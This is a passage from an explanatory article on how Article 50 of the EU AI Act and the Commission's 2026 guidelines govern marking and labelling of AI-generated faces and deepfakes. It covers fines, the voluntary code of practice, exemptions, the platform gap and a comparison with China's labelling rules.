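The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. Providers can choose among watermarks, attached records and other techniques. They don't have to keep a full history of the file, so they can use Content Credentials to comply but aren't required to. Whatever they choose must be reliable in normal conditions and robust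 against common alterations and deliberate attacks, as far as technically feasible.

The Commission also says that providers should not process information about a file's creator for the purpose of marking. The mark on an animated face therefore shows only that AI made the video, and a record of the driver would need another legal basis, such as the driver's consent.

A provider or deployer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the limit is €30 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000.

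A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, gives companies a practical way to comply. Independent experts drew it up, according to Munch (2026) in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. If a company has signed a code that the Commission considers adequate, regulators will mainly check whether the company follows that code, and may reduce a fine because it did. But the Parliament and Council note in the Omnibus that such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a signatory complies with the law.

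### When does a digital double need a label?

The Commission counts a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees as a deepfake, even though nobody intends to deceive them. The company in the earlier example would therefore have to label its clip from the first moment a viewer sees it. A notice at the beginning isn't enough if viewers are likely to join partway through. The duty falls on the company, not on the animators who follow its instructions.

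Digital replicas of dead actors and younger versions of living ones in films can be deepfakes too, but when the film is obviously artistic or fictional, the studio may disclose them in a way that doesn't spoil it. In a closed production process, the studio has to mark only the final output, not the intermediate files, and 3D meshes and point clouds need no mark.

The law is less clear about faces made without generative AI. Both duties cover only content that AI has generated or manipulated, and the Commission gives a rendered frame as an example of simple data processing that needs no mark. If artists sculpt a politician's blend shapes, animate them by hand and render them conventionally, the video may fall outside Article 50 however real it looks. Digital Emily would be a borderline case, since software predicted most of her poses from an animator's examples. Image generators that take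 action units as input are much easier to classify, because they produce synthetic video with AI and the Commission lists replacing or substantially changing a face among the edits that require a mark.

Live avatars have their own exemption. Providers may leave out the mark if the content disappears as people watch it, marking isn't technically feasible, and the people exposed know that AI is involved. A company could meet the last condition with a notice at the start of a call. If somebody recorded or shared the call, the exemption would no longer apply.

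The most obvious gap is that a platform which only distributes other people's videos is neither a provider nor a deployer under Article 50. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks but doesn't read the article as requiring it. Very large platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation, and marks can help them do so. Still, under the AI Act, preserving marks remains largely voluntary at the last step in the table, where a platform can remove everything that earlier programs recorded.

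China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI services to put a hidden label in the file's metadata and a visible one on content such as swapped or generated faces. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads and tell viewers when they find such a label. If the label is missing but the uploader declares the content synthetic, or the platform finds other traces of AI, the notice must say that the video is possibly or suspected to be synthetic. The rules also prohibit maliciously removing or forging labels. They cover more of the steps between a clip's creation and its viewing than Article 50 of the EU AI Act does, but platforms still depend on detection when a video arrives without a label or a declaration.
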